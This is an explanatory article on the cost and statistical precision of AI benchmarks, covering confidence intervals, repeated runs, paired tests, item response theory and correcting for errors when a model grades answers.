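Benchmarks of ability use questions written separately, rather than a held-out fraction of the training data, and good questions are expensive. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per question in the set, not counting the cost of review.

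Easy questions also take work to produce. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Kelly and colleagues wrote 315 families of five similar questions, and at least one model in a test panel had to get each question wrong. Four people then answered the first question of each family. Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families in which fewer than three people got it right, and 115 more after checking for ambiguity and wrong answers. They also removed one question from each remaining family, leaving 544 of the original 1,575.

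Running a model on the questions also costs money. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, paid an average of $10.04 per task to run Claude Opus 5.5 at the highest effort on the tests in its index. At that price, running one model once on 1,000 tasks would cost about $10,000. Benchmark makers also keep many questions private, because published ones can end up in the next model's training text. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions.

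The table gives the sizes of six current benchmarks, the number of times the testers ran each question, and the best score they published in October or November 2026. The half-width comes from the ordinary formula and assumes one run of each question.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Runs of each | Best score | 95% half-width, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 68% | ±2.9 points |
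| Humanity's First Exam | 544 | 6 | 97.8% | ±1.2 |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5 | 33% | ±9.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 3 | 63% | ±11.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computing tasks) | 66 | 3 | 67% | ±11.3 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 5 | 72% | ±13.9 |

Artificial Analysis reports scores on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, as whole percentages without intervals. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. An interval around the top score would run from about 65% to 71%. Artificial Analysis also averages nine tests into an index, on which Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. The last three tests in the table make up 35% of that index. With one run of each task, chance errors on those three tests alone would give the index an interval with a half-width of about 2.5 points.

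Other publishers do report uncertainty. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard for an earlier generation of models, gives a ± figure with every score, starting with 18.57 ± 1.57. These figures match the usual 95% half-width for about 2,360 questions. Each model's rank appears to be one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so seven models with scores from 6.58% to 8.61% share fourth place. This is the overlap rule again, and it is too strict, since even a test that ignores pairing separates the highest and lowest of the seven (p = 0.008).

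In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models to classify text, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty for scores such as precision and recall.

Kelly and colleagues give a 95% interval for every score. The top five models answered between 95.6% and 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, with half-widths of 1.5 to 1.7 points. These intervals are a little wider than the ±1.4 points that the ordinary formula gives for a score of 97%, because they allow for the similarity of the four questions in each family. Some models got at least one answer right in every family, and Kelly and colleagues used the Wilson interval for those scores of 100%. The top two models are 0.5 points apart, which is fewer than three questions. If exactly one of them is right on 2% of questions, telling them apart with 80% power would take about 6,300 questions.

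### Asking the same questions again

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Testers often run each question several times and average the results. Let pᵢ be the chance that a model gets question i right. With R runs of each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{w}{R}\right),$$

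where τ² is the variance of pᵢ between questions and w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation between runs. More runs shrink only the second term. The first comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it.

Both terms can be estimated from the results of Kelly and colleagues, who report the chance that a model gets a question right at least once in four runs and the chance that it gets all four right. If p is the chance of getting a particular question right in one run, and x = p(1 − p), these two chances differ by 4x − 2x². Since x is never more than 1/4, this gap is between 3.5x and 4x. So w, the average of x over all questions, must lie between the average gap divided by 4 and the average gap divided by 3.5.

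| Model | Right on one run | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Share of variance that more runs can remove | Half-width, one run | Half-width, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | about 5% | ±1.2 | ±1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 17–20% | ±2.3 | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 36–41% | ±3.9 | about ±3 |

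The half-widths here treat the 544 questions as independent. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always gets the same questions wrong, so running it six times makes its score almost no more precise. Treating its 3,264 answers as independent would give ±0.5 points, a third of the published half-width.

Repeated runs are more useful for measuring a model's reliability. Kelly and colleagues' main score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, 16 answers in total. The top five models score between 80.5% and 92.4%. This score also separates the models better than single tries do. On single tries, the first and fifth models are 2.2 points apart, and an unpaired test gives p = 0.06. On the stricter score they are 11.9 points apart, and p is 0.003 even though the intervals are about three times as wide. However, the stricter score measures reliability, which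 may not matter to a team that needs only one correct answer.

### Getting more from few questions

The easiest improvement is to use a paired test. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 points, or about 40 questions, which gives p = 0.06 if the two scores are treated as independent. Under McNemar's test, which is paired, the lead would be significant if there were fewer than about 417 questions that only one of the models got right. There would be about 450 such questions if the models' mistakes were unrelated, so even a modest tendency to miss the same questions is enough. The published percentages don't include this count, but anyone with both models' graded answers can work it out.

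Developers can also write variations on a good question, which doesn't require a new idea each time. In Kelly and colleagues' families of similar questions, the correlation between a model's results on questions in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. By the design effect, four such questions give as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 independent ones, so each variation adds half to two thirds as much as a new question. A language model can also write test questions. Rudd and colleagues call the result a "silver" dataset and recommend checking it and gradually improving it until it is as good as one written by experts.

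Testers can also drop questions that don't distinguish models. Artificial Analysis scores models on 40 of CritPt's 70 physics problems, leaving out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. McNemar's test ignores problems that both models solve, so for two models that solve all 30, it gives the same result on 40 problems as on 70. Dropping the 30 widens the gap in percentage points, but it also increases the gap's standard error. The shorter test costs less to run, but it can replace the full one only while new models also solve the 30 easy problems.

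Item response theory, a method from educational testing, chooses questions more systematically. It models the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-g)}},$$

where g is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Kelly and colleagues fitted this formula to 84,864 graded answers. Within each type of task and level of difficulty they picked the questions with the highest a, and released the 28 families that these belonged to. The 112 released questions agree closely with the full set (rank correlation 0.97).

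That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 112 questions are part of the full set and the models ranged from very weak to very strong. At 97% accuracy, 112 questions give a half-width of 3.2 points, which is more than the gap between the first and fifth models. Questions chosen this way can sort models into broad groups, but comparing the leaders takes a larger set.

When grading takes the most work, a language model can grade most of the answers and people can correct for its mistakes. HLE-Diamond and Humanity's First Exam both use a model to grade answers. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that the first had marked wrong, and it flagged 3% of them as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all answers. That review could not catch wrong answers that the first model had marked right.

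As with wrong labels, the remedy is to check a random sample. Suppose a model answers N questions and the grader marks all of them, and people also mark a random n. The corrected estimate is the grader's average mark plus the average difference between the human marks and the grader's marks on the n answers that both graded. It is unbiased however bad the grader is, and when N is much larger than n its variance is roughly

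$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{grader's mark})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(\text{human mark} - \text{grader's mark})}{n}.$$

For a model that is 70% accurate, 500 human marks alone give a half-width of 4.0 points. Adding the grader's marks on 10,000 answers reduces the half-width to 2.2 points if the grader agrees with people on 95% of answers. About 1,700 human marks alone would give the same precision. If the grader agrees with people on only 80% of answers, the half-width stays at 4.0 points.
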